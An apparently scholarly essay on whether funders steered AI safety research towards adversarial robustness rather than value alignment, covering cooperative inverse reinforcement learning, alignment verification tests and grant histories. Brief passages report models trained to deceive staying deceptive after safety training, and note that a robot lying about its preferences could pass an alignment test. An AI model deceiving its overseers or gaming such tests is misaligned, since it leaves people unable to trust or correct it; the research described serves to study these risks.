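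There are signs that companies hold some research back. Strauss and colleagues found that published work declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have deliberately published less to protect its competitive position. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that some safety researchers at DeepMind found it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though this account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous.

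Companies do publish some findings that reflect badly on their own models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that people had used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run a network of fake social media accounts for political influence. In 2024, its researchers found that models trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. That research belongs to the "model organisms" category, for which Delaney and colleagues saw almost no commercial incentive.

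Such reports can also benefit a company by making it look vigilant. Strauss and colleagues use the 2025 report to support their argument because, in their view, Anthropic did not follow it with enough research on preventing misuse. The examples show that companies sometimes publish bad news about their products, but not how much they keep private, since outsiders see only what the companies release.

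The objection is a poor fit for the early work on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and his co-authors demonstrated their attack on GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time that Szegedy and others at Google had built. They changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record, and the network misclassified the image.

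## Who paid for early research on goals and values

The company researchers who worked on the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not need a grant for it. That year, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a mathematical account of how a machine could learn what a person wants. They thanked more funders than most robustness researchers did, including DARPA and a centre sponsored by car makers.

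### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for working out a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function gives higher numbers to outcomes the person likes more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in relying on this technique. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to want the person to have some. The technique also assumes that the robot only watches while the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but someone who makes coffee this way never shows the robot where the spare coffee is kept.

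The Berkeley researchers proposed a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows how to calculate it. At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ, the person takes an action aₜᴴ and the robot takes an action aₜᴿ. Both then receive R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), where θ stands for the person's preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. Together, the players try to maximise the expected value of

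Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because both increase their shared reward, although the rules don't require either.

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

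Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who thinks only about the first turn will make two staples. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, although the person would rather have 50 of each item. The person can avoid this by making one of each on the first turn, because the robot then infers that the two items are equally valuable.

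| Person makes | Reward | Robot makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.10 on the second. Making one of each is always worth 51 in total, while making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ), so the person should make one of each if θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554.

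Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach a machine. They also ran simulations, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, of a robot learning to navigate a grid. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert ones.

The game still requires someone to specify the possible values of θ in advance, and the human player has to know which one is right. The researchers also acknowledged that their ideal solution assumes both players can follow a plan they agreed on beforehand, which isn't feasible when one of them is a real person.

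The game was also very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot that cooks with a person without knowing which recipe she has in mind. The original method considered every possible rule for choosing the person's next action based on the recipe she wants. With two ingredients, each player has three options at every step, because doing nothing is also allowed. If there are six possible recipes, the person has 3⁶ = 729 possible rules, which make 2,187 combinations with the robot's three actions. Malik and colleagues found a way to calculate the person's best action directly, which leaves only the robot's three actions to compare. The original method took more than six minutes with three recipes and ran out of memory with four. The new method solved the problem with six recipes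 in about a third of a second.

Some of the solutions involved signals that the researchers had not programmed. In one version, the person wanted either a sandwich or tomato soup. She started with the tomatoes if she wanted soup and did nothing for one turn if she wanted a sandwich. The robot took this wait to mean that she wanted a sandwich, since she would otherwise have added tomatoes. These human-robot pairs made the right meal every time, whereas pairs using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

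By 2018, other researchers had been attacking image classifiers for five years. Research on goals still relied on simple examples involving sandwiches and soup, which may have discouraged newcomers regardless of who funded the work.

### Who funded the 2016 paper

The acknowledgment credits DARPA's SIMPLEX programme, a Defense Sciences Office contract, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute. Dylan Hadfield-Menell also had a graduate fellowship from the NSF.

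SIMPLEX stands for Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery. In DARPA's *New Mathematical Tools Seen as Key to Maximizing Value of Scientific Data* (2014), programme manager Reza Ghanadan said he wanted better ways to "represent complex forms of knowledge in computable form". The aim was to help scientists combine data from different fields and form new hypotheses. The programme page, DARPA's *SIMPLEX*, lists neuroscience, materials science, climate science and autonomous systems among the fields of interest.

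Other SIMPLEX projects had little to do with robots. Design World reports that QuesTek Innovations, which applied the programme's ideas to materials science, had a three-year contract worth $3.25 million. DARPA also publicised a Stanford method for finding recurring patterns in large networks, such as those formed by interacting proteins in a cell.

DARPA did not mention human values in its descriptions of SIMPLEX. The Berkeley research fits the programme because a person's preferences are a complex form of knowledge and a household robot is an autonomous system, but many other projects would also have fitted. DARPA seems to have paid for general mathematical tools, and the researchers used some of the money to study values, much as the Oxford researchers used a robotics grant to study local robustness.

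The number of the contract from the Defense Sciences Office, part of DARPA, dates it to 2015. The contract may or may not have been part of SIMPLEX. In a briefing that March, Urban (2015) listed "Supervised Autonomy" among DARPA's themes. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government, reported that the Defense Sciences Office was inviting proposals on this theme and several others, including mathematics. Research on a robot that learns its objective from a person would suit such a call, but the acknowledgment does not describe the contract's purpose.

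*Driver's Ed* (Clark, 2016) reported that Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Nvidia, Samsung, Qualcomm and Panasonic were each giving the Berkeley Deep Drive Center $300,000, or $2.1 million altogether. The money was to support 20 to 30 graduate students a year. The companies wanted to catch up with Google, which was well ahead in self-driving cars. By October 2016, the sponsors also included Bosch, Honda and Hyundai (The Auto Channel, 2016).

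The university selected the projects. Sponsors could comment on proposals, meet the researchers and use the results commercially without negotiating a separate licence. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with three others, was also a principal investigator at the centre. He could therefore influence its research, and the car companies probably did not request a theory of value alignment.

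The theory was still relevant to them. Clark's list of planned topics included ways for machines to learn from human drivers, a natural use of inverse reinforcement learning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named self-driving cars among the machines that need the right objectives. But most of the centre's work was more conventional. Gardner Web's *ZF Joins Berkley AI Consortium* describes the centre's focus as detecting pedestrians and predicting what they will do, classifying scenes, and choosing a car's actions. When the supplier Continental partnered with the centre in 2018, Robotics and Automation News (2018) reported that the work would focus on making networks faster and protecting AI in safety-critical uses.

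The other two funders were set up to deal with the risks of advanced technology. Stuart Russell, another of the four, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had asked for research of this kind in 2015.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

In January 2015 the institute invited proposals for a programme to which Elon Musk had given $10 million. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces the call for proposals. The institute attached the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, and took from it four questions for computer scientists. They can all be asked about a robot vacuum cleaner:

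- Verification could mean proving that the robot never drives over the edge of a staircase, given an accurate map.
- Validity is what the dirt-dumping robot lacks, even if it meets every requirement its designers wrote down.
- Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation. Someone might put a sticker on the floor that makes the robot mistake the staircase for a flat surface.
- Control is about whether people can still direct the system once it is running, for instance by switching it off.

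Local robustness belongs under verification when a researcher tries to prove it, and under security when the concern is an attacker. Goal and value properties belong mainly under validity and control. The institute did not rank these four areas, but it gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable.

The institute expected to spend about half of the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, and to split the rest equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics. Project grants were to range from $100,000 to $500,000, and grants for policy centres from $500,000 to $2 million. Some awards were smaller. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), by the founder of a small forecasting project, reports an award of $49,310.

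Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and 37 teams received money. The institute gives the total as $6.5 million, while Grace put it at around $7 million. The table sorts 34 of the projects by the main subject of their summaries.

| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, preferences and moral judgment | 10 | Learning what people want from choices that are not always rational |
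| Unfamiliar or altered inputs | 4 | Systems that detect unexpected changes and ask people for help |
| Proofs and guarantees | 3 | Proofs that an AI program carries out its mathematics correctly |
| Deliberate attacks | 1 | Tools for testing learning systems against manipulated data |
| Explanations | 1 | Robots that explain their decisions |
| Several AI systems interacting | 3 | Risks to financial markets from automated traders |
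| Policy, law, economics, forecasting and education | 12 | A joint research centre for Oxford and Cambridge |

Some projects could go in more than one row. The ten in the first row include attempts to build an agent that does not resist correction and a study of whether a system's motives change as it learns. Only one of the 34 summaries mentions pixel changes too slight for people to see. When a funder asked for research on validity and control as well as verification and security, it funded twice as many projects on goals as on attacks and altered inputs.

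The institute's page doesn't give the amount for each subject, but it can be roughly estimated. Excluding the policy centre's $500,000 to $2 million, the other 36 teams received an average of about $125,000 to $180,000 each. If the ten projects on goals were of average size, they cost between $1.25 million and $1.8 million in total.

One of these grants was Russell's. Its summary describes the core of the project as "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", which is what the 2016 paper presented. The grant matches the paper much more closely than the SIMPLEX or Deep Drive Center funding does. Full proposals were due in May 2015, so Russell's team had chosen the idea before it received the money. Russell had also helped to write the agenda that the institute attached to its call for proposals. He therefore shaped what the funder asked for and then did the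 work, which is an example of the mutual enlistment that Widder and colleagues found in defence research.

The institute wanted to support research that "would otherwise go unperformed due to lack of available resources". It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good one for funding from the NSF, DARPA or companies, though it expected some overlap. But the Berkeley researchers received support from all three. Value alignment research therefore depended less on special funding than the institute believed, at least for well-known professors who could fit it into broader programmes.

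There is also evidence that a shortage of money limited the field. Open Philanthropy worked with the institute while it assessed the proposals, concluded that there were more good ones than the institute could fund, and added $1,186,000, roughly a sixth of the final total. The proposals covered policy and economics as well as goals, so it is unclear how many projects on goals would have gone unfunded without this money. But researchers evidently had ideas for such projects in 2015 and were willing to work on them if someone would pay.

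### Philanthropic money for robustness

Philanthropies worried about advanced AI also paid for research on robustness. Percy Liang of Stanford University was among those who reported on their work under the 2015 programme. One funded project aimed to develop learning methods that would work reliably under the worst conditions within a "safe" range and would detect their own failures.

In 2018 Liang published a well-known defence against adversarial examples with Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt. For a network with one hidden layer, they calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack of a given size could do, and trained the network to lower that limit. On handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could push the error rate above 35%.

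The institute's money probably helped fund this defence, since Liang's grant could run until 2018 and the subject is close to the idea of preparing for the worst case. If so, a programme created because of fears about superhuman AI helped pay for one of the best-known proofs of local robustness.

Open Philanthropy's later support for robustness is better documented. Around 2021, it recommended a grant of $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Mądry's research at MIT, about a fifth of the total the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. It also recommended $330,000 for David Wagner at Berkeley, who had developed strong attacks with Nicholas Carlini, and it said Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University would receive the same amount.

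Younger researchers received similar sums. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford, who had worked with Mądry on the 2017 training method. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California* records a $320,000 grant for Robin Jia in August 2021. Raghunathan received support in the same month, and Open Philanthropy later recommended another $343,235 for her research on adversarial examples. The six grants total about $3.1 million, probably more than the institute's 2015 round provided for research on goals.

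In the grant descriptions for Mądry, Wagner, Kolter, Tsipras and Jia, Open Philanthropy justified the work as "a means to improve AI safety". It classed all six grants under potential risks from advanced AI, but the descriptions do not explain how resistance to small changes in an image would reduce those risks. Open Philanthropy may have hoped that methods for handling the worst case would also work on more capable systems, or that the money would draw respected researchers towards its other concerns.

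Mądry and Wagner had already done their best-known work on robustness with other funders' money, so Open Philanthropy was supporting a subject that others had established. If these grants influenced anyone's choice of topic, they more likely influenced the early-career researchers, who had less research funding of their own.

Open Philanthropy still supported research on goals. Its grant to start Russell's centre was larger than the six robustness grants combined. In October 2021 it also invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. The list did not include robustness to small changes, which Open Philanthropy had funded two months earlier. Its staff seem to have treated goals and robustness as parts of one problem. Open Philanthropy has since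 changed its name to Coefficient Giving and issued much larger calls for proposals.

### Military money for testing values

Also in 2021, researchers at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin worked out how to check whether a robot shares a person's values. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) compares their method to a driving test, where an examiner can't watch a new driver in every situation but a few well-chosen questions may be enough. Daniel Brown, the first author, later proposed "unit tests" for alignment at the University of Utah.

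They defined alignment by its cost to the person. A robot that follows a policy π is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − Vᵖ(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

V*(s) is the most reward the person could expect starting from state s, and Vᵖ(s) is the reward the person can expect from s if the robot follows π. If ε is 0, the robot always does as well as possible by the person's standards.

One of their tests involves a robot crossing an island. The person gives 50 points for reaching the green goal, −1 for each white square on the way and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to test the robot: whether it would rather go to the goal or visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares or blue ones. A robot that uses 100, −2 and −100 instead should also pass, because it makes all the same choices.

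Each answer gives an inequality that the robot's reward function must satisfy. Suppose two routes both reach the goal, one across three white squares and the other across five, and ignore the discount for later rewards. The robot prefers the shorter route only if it gives white squares a negative value. Each further answer rules out more possible reward functions. The test is complete when every remaining reward function would lead to behaviour the person considers best.

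The proof assumes that the robot consistently pursues some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses, such as the colours of the squares. A robot that lied about its preferences could pass the test.

Brown and colleagues showed that a finite number of observations can't prove a robot is exactly aligned if nothing else is known about how it chooses. For example, a robot that moves at random in four directions has about one chance in a million of giving ten correct answers in a row, so an examiner who sees ten correct answers can't completely rule out that the robot is moving at random.

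People can rarely write down their reward function, so the researchers generated tests from a person's preferences between pairs of short drives in a simulator. When the preferences were simulated, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six questions. In a small trial with real human preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

The method turns a vague requirement about values into conditions that a computer can check, roughly as Reluplex did for collision avoidance. It also shows that precise guarantees about goals were possible when researchers could describe those goals with a few features. However, the driving simulator was far simpler than a real road, and the test is only as good as the preferences it uses.

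The NSF and the research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force funded Brown and colleagues, who did not thank any philanthropy or car company. Most of the money supported the two laboratories in general, so those funders may not have known about this project in advance. The exception is a 2019 Army cooperative agreement, which the researchers say sponsored the work itself. This form of award suggests that the Army was closely involved.

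DARPA published its call for GARD, which excluded game theory and agent models, in the same year as that agreement. One part of the Pentagon was therefore keeping these subjects out of a programme on deception while another was paying for research on whether a robot has the right goals.

Two of the clearest early papers on value alignment had military support, and one also had money from car makers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that defence and car money led researchers away from values. Philanthropies concerned about advanced AI, for their part, spent millions of dollars on adversarial examples. How narrowly a funder defined the subject seems to have mattered more than what kind of organisation it was. SIMPLEX and the Deep Drive Center left researchers room to study values, whereas the rules for GARD left very little.

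The claim could still be true of the field as a whole. These are only a handful of well-known papers, so they cannot show what share of defence or car funding went to research on values. Few funders asked for such research directly, and those that did had much less to spend. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, including its grants for policy and education, totalled less than a fifth of the budget that German car makers and their partners had for pedestrian detection in the KI Absicherung project.

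## Whether the money changed the choice or followed it

Defence agencies, science councils and philanthropies all paid for research on both robustness and goals, so a paper's funder does not explain why researchers chose its subject. Money changed the choice only if they would otherwise have studied something else. Nobody can observe that directly, but it helps to check whether the money came before researchers chose the topic, whether one funder paid for work on different properties, whether different funders paid for work on the same property, and whether researchers adopted a funder's wording or scores.

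### Four checks on the earlier cases

An early grant is evidence of steering only if the funder also asked for the topic.

| Research | Did the money come before the topic? | Did the funder ask for the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first papers on adversarial examples | Yes, as salaries | No sign of it |
| Reluplex, with Intel's support | No, the team had already chosen the aircraft networks | No |
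| Oxford's search for changed labels, with EPSRC's robotics grant | Yes | No, the grant was for safe and useful robots |
| Training for local robustness by Mądry and colleagues, with NSF money | Yes, for at least one grant | No, that grant dates from 2011, before the discovery |
| Defences built for DARPA's GARD programme | No, the topic was six years old | Yes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, with Future of Life Institute money | No, the team had already chosen the idea | Yes, using an agenda that one of the researchers had helped to write |

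No funder in the six cases both paid first and named the topic. The early money was general, and the specific requests were for existing topics. But well-known early papers are the least likely to show funders steering research, because a funder can hardly request a discovery that nobody expects. A student who began work on defences in 2020, by contrast, could have chosen the topic after reading the GARD call.

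Individual funders also paid for research on very different properties. The US Army used cooperative agreements to support both Papernot's attacks on image classifiers and Brown and his colleagues' tests of robots' values. DARPA, the NSF and Open Philanthropy each supported work on both robustness and goals. A reader could therefore infer which property a paper studied if GARD funded it, but not if the Army did.

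Many funders paid for research on the same property, robustness. Of the 91 robustness papers that Albert and colleagues examined, 49 had a known funder but no military one. Albert and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their results suggest government and military funding drives many of the field's advances. Their counts can't establish that, because they show who paid, not what would have happened without that funding. The variety of funders doesn't rule out influence either. If DARPA, the NSF and Intel had each been willing to fund a certain paper, losing one of them would have changed nothing, but losing all three might have stopped it.

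There is little sign that researchers copied what funders wrote. DARPA based the formulas in its GARD program on accuracy under attack, which Mądry and his colleagues had already reported in 2017. In their 2020 impact statements, 36 of 88 papers gave a specific example of how people might use the work, mostly involving self-driving cars and healthcare, although about a third of all 88 papers had military funding. Researchers may have avoided mentioning weapons in a statement about benefits to society, so these examples are only weak evidence against funders' influence.

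A grant proposal can closely match a funder's priorities without revealing why the researchers chose their topic. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, cites the recollections of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of rule-based AI at Stanford. He recalled that DARPA once expected applicants to explain the military value of their work, but what the applicants knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". Officials found the explanations so poor that they wrote those passages themselves, and the researchers never saw what the officials had written.

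### When DARPA chose the score

DARPA's work on speech recognition in the 1980s is a much clearer case of steering. Koch and Peterson write that for decades before that, the agency had given leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and a small group of grant holders helped DARPA plan its next projects. Funders lost patience in the 1980s, when AI systems built from hand-written rules failed to deliver what their promoters had promised.

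In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not been given before, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method that finds the most probable sequence of words for a given sequence of sounds. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won decisively.

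Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". DARPA chose the task and the score before researchers changed their minds about the models. DARPA did not invent them, and faster computers had made them more practical, but its contest settled a dispute that had continued through years of debate.

This way of judging research then spread without DARPA. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency with the authority and resources to make it the norm in AI. Such a benchmark has four parts: something to predict, a standard dataset divided into training and evaluation examples, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Local robustness fits this format because a researcher can keep the images, correct labels and accuracy score, and add only an attack of a fixed size. Nobody had a comparable dataset of situations labelled with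 the right goal.

DARPA may therefore have favoured robustness indirectly, by helping to teach researchers in the 1980s to value work they could score. That influence is hard to measure. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the contests, and counted publications on five approaches to AI, not on safety properties, among 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose steeply from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed flat. They argue that benchmarks encouraged this narrowing, because the safest way to publish was to improve slightly on the current best system. They also credit cheap graphics processors, huge datasets and technology companies' money, and the publication counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

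### Explanations that do not depend on funders

The simplest explanation other than funding is that researchers can test local robustness without a full specification. If this is right, a team should study broader properties where it can write them down and robustness where it can't, even when its funding stays the same. Katz and his colleagues did almost exactly that with the aircraft networks. Intel's grant supported the Reluplex research as a whole, so it can't be the reason the team treated the two kinds of property differently. The verification competition has a similar split between control systems and image classifiers.

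Funding could still have had some influence under this explanation, because specifications are expensive to write. If more funders had paid for writing them, as German car makers and the German government did for pedestrian detection, researchers might have had more properties to check.

Researchers also tend to choose questions that suit the tools they already have. One of the machine learning researchers whom Work interviewed compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer and hitting everything with it. Specialists in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that programs and circuits behave correctly, already had solvers for equations and inequalities. If tools guided their choices, the properties they studied should have changed when the tools did, even without a new sponsor. This happened on a small scale in the verification competition, where researchers proposed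 new kinds of question as soon as the file format allowed them. But proof tools do not explain the discovery of adversarial examples, which came from researchers studying how image networks represent their inputs.

Security researchers, by contrast, brought a habit of looking for an attacker. Their influence would explain why researchers kept breaking one another's defences, and why the same people studied corrupted training data and stolen models. Albert and colleagues found the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders good in 38 of the 88 impact statements from 2020, and found it rejected in only eight. If funding explained the choice of topics, we would expect researchers to have studied the attacks that sponsors feared most, but by DARPA's own account, most academics ignored the physical attacks it wanted them to study. The two explanations do overlap. Carlini and Wagner, for example,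 drew on an Air Force award that predated the discovery of adversarial examples.

Shared datasets offer another explanation. *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023) describes benchmark datasets as a way to coordinate researchers around shared problems. This would explain why people with no aviation funding tested their programs on ACAS Xu, and why so many robustness papers used the same collections of digits and small photographs. It also helps explain why research on goals, where two groups could not easily compare results, grew slowly.

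Funders also pay for datasets. Koch and Peterson note that MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in many early robustness papers, was an improved version of a dataset from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Public money also helped produce the collision-avoidance system behind ACAS Xu. In both cases government money made a topic easier to study, although the officials who spent it had probably never heard of adversarial examples.

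The lack of a specification best explains which property researchers chose, because it accounts for differences within a single paper. Tools, security habits and datasets better explain who took up the topic and how they studied it. None of these four factors explains how many people could afford to work on it.

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The best measurements of how much funding steers scientists' choice of topic come from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much more money scientists would need to move away from their usual work. He paired each targeted competition at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with every scientist who might have applied, which produced about 20 million pairs. On average, a scientist applied in about one of every 1,800 pairs.

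A program scored how closely each competition's subject matched the scientist's earlier papers. Two documents score highly if they share many terms that are rare in other documents. Myers then compared how much the chance of applying rose with this similarity and how much it rose with the money on offer, allowing for the number of rivals a scientist could expect.

He found that it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to offset a shift of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the similarity scores. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. The shift is small. In one of his examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects, each about a standard deviation further away, are a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against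 a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

Similarity affected the chance of applying much more than money did. Across Myers's measures of similarity, a one-standard-deviation increase raised that chance by about three to nine times as much as an equivalent increase in the sum on offer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

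If machine learning researchers behaved in the same way, most of the grants in this history were too small to draw an established scientist into a very different topic. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 project grants averaged less than $200,000. Such grants would mainly have attracted people who already worked on related topics, and the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme did mostly attract specialists in control theory and formal methods.

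There are two reasons to expect machine learning researchers to change topics more easily than the scientists Myers studied. Myers attributes the difficulty of changing topics partly to laboratory equipment, which often costs over $100,000 for a single piece, whereas Huang and his colleagues checked image networks on a laptop. His figures also describe scientists with an established record, while a doctoral student has much less to give up, and a young, fast-growing field contains many students. Funders may therefore have had more influence over people entering the field than over the professors named on the grants.

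NIH staff told Myers that they used these competitions to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Members of Congress could also request a topic, but staff usually widened it. After the Zika outbreak, for example, the agency included a Zika vaccine in a broader call about dangerous pathogens. The Future of Life Institute similarly used its 2015 call to seek work that would otherwise go undone, but DARPA's GARD call described a field that was already growing rapidly.

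### Federal and private money

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers in narrow fields where total federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The study used payroll records for research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, covering about 18,000 people.

| Outcome after a large federal cut | Change |
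|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being named as an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |

Private money replaced only part of what the government had withdrawn, and companies often claimed rights over the results, which federal agencies typically did not. Of the patents owned by private firms, over 40% belonged to the firm that had funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. The lost publications tended to be more basic and more often cited.

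Babina and colleagues have good evidence that the source of money affects how much researchers publish and who owns the results, but they did not test whether researchers moved to other questions. Their publication data also came from PubMed, a biomedical database that omits most machine learning papers. In robustness, company-funded research was often published openly. Google's researchers published their attacks, and the Reluplex team put its program online while Intel was supporting it. Without federal money, the field would probably have been smaller and perhaps more dependent on companies, but researchers could still have studied the same property.

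### Military money in physics and computer proof

Historians of physics have argued since the 1980s over whether military funding steered research. The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954 (Kaiser, *Cold War Classroom*, MIT lecture, 2020).

Forman (1987), in *Behind quantum electronics*, argued that this military money changed the character of physics by drawing physicists towards techniques and devices, such as the maser, a microwave amplifier that preceded the laser. In his view, the military was using physicists who mistakenly believed they were using it to pay for their own interests.

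Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but objected to the idea that their money distorted physics. A historian would have to know where physics would otherwise have gone, and Kevles doubted that it had any natural course. Physicists also advised the government on military technology, so they helped shape the demands they then met. His account resembles the "mutual enlistment" that Widder and colleagues found in AI funding.

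The two historians disagreed partly because the military provided 98% of the money, which left hardly any civilian-funded physics to show what physicists would have done without it. Robustness research is easier to judge because many papers without military funding covered the same attacks and defences. This doesn't answer Forman completely, since civilian-funded researchers may follow a direction that military money set earlier, but in this case the earliest papers came from Google.

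The history of computer proof offers a closer parallel. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how concern about secrecy shaped US research on proving programs correct. The National Security Agency wanted assurance that a shared computer would not pass classified information to users without clearance. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's criteria for secure computers reserved the highest rating for systems whose designers had formally specified the design and shown that it met a mathematical model of security. This gave researchers a reason to prove one kind of property, and to prove it about the design rather than every line of the finished program.

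The Pentagon's criteria made a funder's interest a condition for the top rating. Nothing comparable happened with local robustness, since GARD scored only the teams that joined it and ISO declined to set detailed requirements for neural networks in cars. MacKenzie's history complicates the explanation based on tools, because some of the expertise that formal methods researchers brought to neural networks came from a field that security agencies had supported for decades. Those agencies may have influenced the researchers' choices without paying for any of the new work.

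### Enlarging, selecting and creating a topic

Saying that funders steered the field can mean that they expanded work on a topic, favored some existing topics over others, or created a new one.

Money very probably increased the amount of research on robustness. Most of the 91 papers from 2020 had at least one outside funder, and it is unlikely that all of them would have appeared without grants, fellowships or company support. Babina and colleagues' results also make it likely that losing a large funder reduces output even when other funders step in. The size of the effect is unknown. Some researchers would have continued on salaries or general grants, as Google's employees and the Oxford group did.

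There is good evidence that individual programmes selected research by subject. GARD's rules excluded some subjects, and the Future of Life Institute's call brought in more projects on goals than on attacks or altered inputs. But these programmes favoured different subjects, and German car makers favoured a third, the whole safety argument. Selection could explain the field's preference for robustness only if funders as a group favoured it more than researchers already did. No one has shown this, and researchers had strong reasons of their own to prefer robustness.

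Funders may have had more effect through the work they did not fund. The institute had more good proposals in 2015 than it could afford, so if larger funders had made similar offers, more researchers, particularly students, might have worked on goals. This is the most plausible version of the claim that money shaped the choice, but little is public about the applicants it depends on.

The evidence indicates that research on adversarial examples did not begin at a funder's request, since the programmes devoted to the problem came years after the discovery. Aviation is a partial exception, because researchers would not have had that particular test without the publicly funded collision-avoidance system, though they could still have invented Reluplex and tried it on something else.

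### Records that could settle the question

The most useful missing records are rejected proposals. If the NSF turned down many applications about goals between 2013 and 2022 while funding similar ones about robustness, that would be strong evidence that the agency selected which topics were studied. If it received almost none, researchers had chosen other topics before the agency made any decision. Some might still have decided not to apply because they expected rejection, so an investigator would also need to ask people who never applied.

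Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff would show what a grant changed. If an agency scores proposals from 0 to 100 and funds those that reach 80, applicants who scored 79 and 80 should be very similar, apart from the money. If 60% of the winners' papers over the next five years were about robustness, compared with 30% of the losers', the grant probably made a large difference. If the figures were 60% and 57%, most of the losers had found other money for the same work.

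Such a comparison needs many applicants near the funding cutoff. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems produced only 11 projects, so an investigator would have to combine data from many programmes. Another approach is to compare equally good proposals, as Myers did. That was possible because the NIH groups applications by scientific subject for review but funds them from the separate budgets of institutes that specialise in particular diseases. The NSF's files might contain cases where its budgeting happened to allow a similar comparison.

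Even a perfect comparison of winners and losers would miss part of a funder's influence. Everyone who applied to GARD had already decided to propose work on deception, so the losers' work can't show what applicants would have studied if DARPA had never issued the call. To measure that, an investigator would have to follow all the researchers who could have applied, as Myers did, and compare their papers before and after the announcement.

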